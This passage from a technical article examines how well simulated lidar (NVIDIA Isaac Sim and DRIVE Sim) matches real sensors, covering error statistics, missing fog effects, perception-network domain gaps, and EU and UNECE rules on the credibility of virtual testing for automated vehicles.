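The first term is the bias and the second the scatter. If the shapes differ, the second part of the error is at least as large as this formula gives. Applied to the figures in NVIDIA's captions for the 5% panel, the formula gives:

| Test | Difference in average | Difference in spread | *W* | Share of *W²* from scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 m | +0.072 | −0.050 | 0.088 | 33% |
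| 101.5 m | +0.017 | −0.133 | 0.134 | 98% |
| 103 m, behind plexiglass | +0.191 | −0.203 | 0.279 | 53% |

At 22.5 metres, the simulated lidar's main error is that it returns too many points, which an engineer might correct by adjusting a setting. At 101.5 metres, the average number of points is almost right, and nearly all the error comes from too little variation. Comparing only the averages would make the simulation look better at 101.5 metres, although its total error is larger there.

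Adding random noise until the spreads match may not solve the problem. If glare makes the real lidar lose the target for ten scans in a row, and the simulated one loses it in ten scattered scans, *W* can still be zero. Ten lost scans in a row are far more dangerous when a truck is approaching a worker, so the engineer also has to compare how long the losses last.

### Does the neural network behave the same way?

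A perception test can reveal differences that point counts miss, but its result depends on the network and the scene as well as the simulated lidar. In many studies, researchers train a network on simulated scans of an invented city and test it on scans of a real one. If the network does badly, the cause could be the lidar simulation, the unfamiliar streets, or different rules for labelling objects.

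In *Mind the Domain Gap*, Duc, Lai and colleagues (2025) reduced this confusion by simulating a real place. They built a virtual copy of its streets and buildings for CARLA, using buildings modelled by hand from real point clouds. The real and simulated point clouds shared 12 classes, including pedestrians, vehicles and road surfaces, and the researchers trained networks to assign one of these to each point. Performance held up when half of the data was simulated and half real.

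This is encouraging for companies that want to label fewer real point clouds by hand. It does not show that a network will miss the same people in simulation as in reality, which is necessary for simulated test data, because data can be useful for training without reproducing the same failures.

Duc and colleagues cite an earlier study in which using simulated data reduced a network's accuracy by up to 38% compared with real data. But other results they cite show that switching between two kinds of real scanner can reduce performance just as much. A network trained on data from a stationary survey scanner scored 76.5%, and its score fell to 32.0% on data from a scanner on a moving vehicle. A poor result on simulated data may therefore be due more to the scan pattern than to unrealistic physics.

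Manivasagam and colleagues, whose earlier work Degenstein and colleagues cite, studied how differences between real and simulated lidar data affect detection, motion prediction and route planning. They found that many details contribute, including the shapes of people and vehicles, distortion while the lidar moves, lost points, false points and multiple echoes. Correcting the beam angles alone would not fix most of these.

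Developers should also compare real and simulated results encounter by encounter, because overall detection rates can match by coincidence. Suppose a company stages 1,000 encounters between its truck and a person, then recreates each one in the simulator, and the network misses 20 people in both. If it misses the same 20 encounters, the simulation probably reproduces what makes those people hard to detect. If the two sets of misses have no encounters in common, the matching 2% miss rates are a coincidence, and retraining the network to handle the simulated misses may do nothing for the real ones.

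### Fog that affects only the cameras

In 2025 a user of Isaac Sim 4.2 found that adding fog to a scene obscured the camera images but had no effect on the lidar, no matter how dense the fog was. A reply in the thread, *Fog and Volumetrics Do Not Affect LiDAR Sensor (RTX LiDAR)*, confirmed that the fog was a visual effect with no physical connection to the simulated lidar. This still appears to be true in December 2026, because the lidar model includes no weather except rain.

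The mismatch is especially misleading for a machine that combines a camera with a lidar. In the earlier fog example, the lidar and camera each miss half of all people in fog and one in 1,000 in clear air. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss one person in four in fog. In the simulator, the camera still misses half, but the lidar performs as if the air were clear, so both miss only one person in 2,000, a rate 500 times lower than in real fog.

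A developer can simulate fog by weakening each echo according to the range equation. With a visibility of 50 metres, an echo from 20 metres away keeps about 9% of its clear-air strength. But fog also produces its own echoes, which can hide the target, as they did in Ikeda and colleagues' experiment. A model that only weakens the target's echo will therefore be too optimistic.

Simulated glass may also be unreliable. In the thread *Isaac sim 6.0 What are the functions of the RTX Sensor?*, the user whose points looked too clean also reported that beams no longer passed through glass, which they remembered working in version 4.5. NVIDIA suggested allowing three echoes per beam instead of two, then closed the thread before anyone found the cause. A company that relies on beams passing through glass should repeat its glass test after each upgrade. The DRIVE Sim results with plexiglass apply to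 an older product and a different lidar.

### How regulators judge simulation evidence

Vehicle regulators accept simulation results as evidence if the manufacturer can show the simulation is credible. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the talks on international vehicle rules, first addressed this in guidelines. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) lists a July 2024 proposal to turn the guidelines into provisions for UN rules on automated driving.

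The EU already has a detailed framework. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated cars, buses and lorries for certain uses, such as fixed routes and valet parking. It judges a simulation by its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. The manufacturer has to document how it manages the software, who uses it and where the data come from, and then complete several technical steps:

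- **Verification:** The manufacturer checks that the program solves its equations correctly and does not behave unrealistically for unusual inputs.
- **Sensitivity analysis:** It changes the inputs slightly to find out which ones matter most. For example, reducing a coat's reflectance from 1.8% to 1.6% shortens a lidar's range from 14.8 to 14.0 metres, so the manufacturer has to know the reflectance accurately.
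- **Validation:** It compares the simulation with reality. It can test the simulated lidar alone, then with the virtual surroundings, and finally as part of the whole vehicle.
- **Uncertainty:** It estimates how errors in the inputs, settings and assumptions affect the result, and adds a safety margin where necessary.

A maker of driverless trucks could apply the same principle. Suppose that its simulation gives a detection range of 15 metres, and that the real range turns out to be 1 metre shorter on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Allowing for five standard deviations leaves:

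*15 − 1 − 5 × 0.5 = 11.5 m*

For the outdoor truck in the earlier stopping calculations, this would lower the speed limit from 5.2 to 4.5 metres per second.

The European Commission also requires manufacturers to describe the variance of any simulation with random elements, and to be able to repeat a run exactly. Such an assessment should bring up results like DRIVE Sim's narrow spread at 101.5 metres. However, the regulation sets no tolerance for the match between simulated and real results. The manufacturer chooses the measures and the tolerance, and has to justify them.

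*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises five frameworks for assessing simulations because they rely largely on developers' reports about their own work, which is a particular weakness when an outside supplier provides the model. The frameworks also assess one model at a time, although errors can arise when models are combined. For example, a lidar model may be accurate for any reflectance the user enters, and a coat model may look perfect in camera images, but together they give the wrong range if the coat model has no infrared reflectance value.

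EU approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The authority has to carry out or witness physical tests that include, where relevant, a pedestrian standing in the lane, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. These tests can reveal gross failures in detection but not rare misses.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) added tests for automated valet parking and left the credibility framework unchanged. The car has to stop for the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. Testers place the object behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps, in the middle of a parking space, and in other positions. The object resembles the test cylinder for safety scanners, but the manufacturer specifies it, and its definition does not include how much light it reflects.

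### The UN regulation of 2026

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted new rules for automated driving that require manufacturers to ensure their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

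According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) and monitoring on the road than on tests with fixed pass marks. Two manufacturers could therefore validate their simulated lidars against different tolerances and both win approval.

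At a May 2026 workshop on virtual testing in vehicle rules more generally, participants had not yet agreed on how to handle uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility (GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026)).

A parallel global regulation is meant for countries with other approval systems, including the United States. The law firm Sidley says the regulation's approach combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries that sign up to such regulations are expected to begin bringing them into national law but can decline if they explain why.

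Some virtual tests leave out sensor performance. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, lets manufacturers assume perfect perception under its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing*. The virtual sensors must have the right position, range and viewing angles, but they are allowed to detect everything within that area. Such a test can show whether a car brakes early enough after detecting a pedestrian, but not whether it will detect the pedestrian.

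None of these vehicle rules apply to warehouse robots. The closest equivalent for those robots is the set of simulation rules in the draft successor to IEC TS 62998-1.

### Why millions of simulated encounters are not enough

Learned perception needs an enormous amount of testing, which simulation seems to make practical. Supporting a limit of one miss in ten million encounters takes roughly 30 million test encounters. A computer cluster running 1,000 ten-second encounters at a time could complete them in three and a half days.

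The result would apply to simulated people. For real ones, the company has to add the total variation distance *D* between the simulated and real sensor data, as it would for any change of conditions:

*P(real miss) ≤ P(simulated miss) + D*

For the sum to stay near one in ten million, *D* has to be that small as well. Measuring a difference that small directly takes about as many real encounters as the simulation was supposed to replace. Each of NVIDIA's tests used 200 real point clouds. Even with no misses, and even if successive scans of a stationary panel counted as independent, that many would show only that the real lidar misses the target less than 1.5% of the time, a bound 150,000 times the limit.

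Simulation works better when the claim depends mainly on geometry or on a comparison. If a fork blocks the beams in an accurate 3D model of the truck, it will block them on the real truck. In a regression test, a company runs old and new software through the same simulated scenes to check whether an update has made anything worse. If the old version misses ten people in 10,000 encounters and the new one misses 100, something has probably gone wrong, even if neither number matches the real miss rate. An unchanged result is weaker evidence, since the update may have made the software worse only in conditions that the simulator leaves out, such as fog.

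| Claim about a truck | What simulation can contribute | Physical evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The scanners cover both sides | A map of the areas that wheels, forks or racks block | The height and tilt of the mounted scanners |
| The protective field fits the aisle | A comparison of fields and racks along the whole route | A drive along the narrowest aisles |
| A software update has not made perception worse | The same thousands of scenes for both versions | Tests in conditions that the simulator leaves out |
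| The truck stops once it has detected a person | Many combinations of speed, position and delay | Braking distances with a full load |
| The scanner detects dark clothes | The positions where the fewest beams hit a leg | The black test cylinder in front of the real scanner |
| The network rarely misses people | Postures and scenes that cause trouble | Encounters with many different people |
| The truck can work in fog | Very little with Isaac Sim's current lidar model | Measurements in fog of known density |

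Simulation can also make the physical tests more efficient. A company might simulate a worker at 10,000 positions around the truck, find the 50 where the fewest lidar points land on the worker, and test those first with the real lidar. It should also test some positions chosen at random, because the simulation may be wrong about which ones are difficult.
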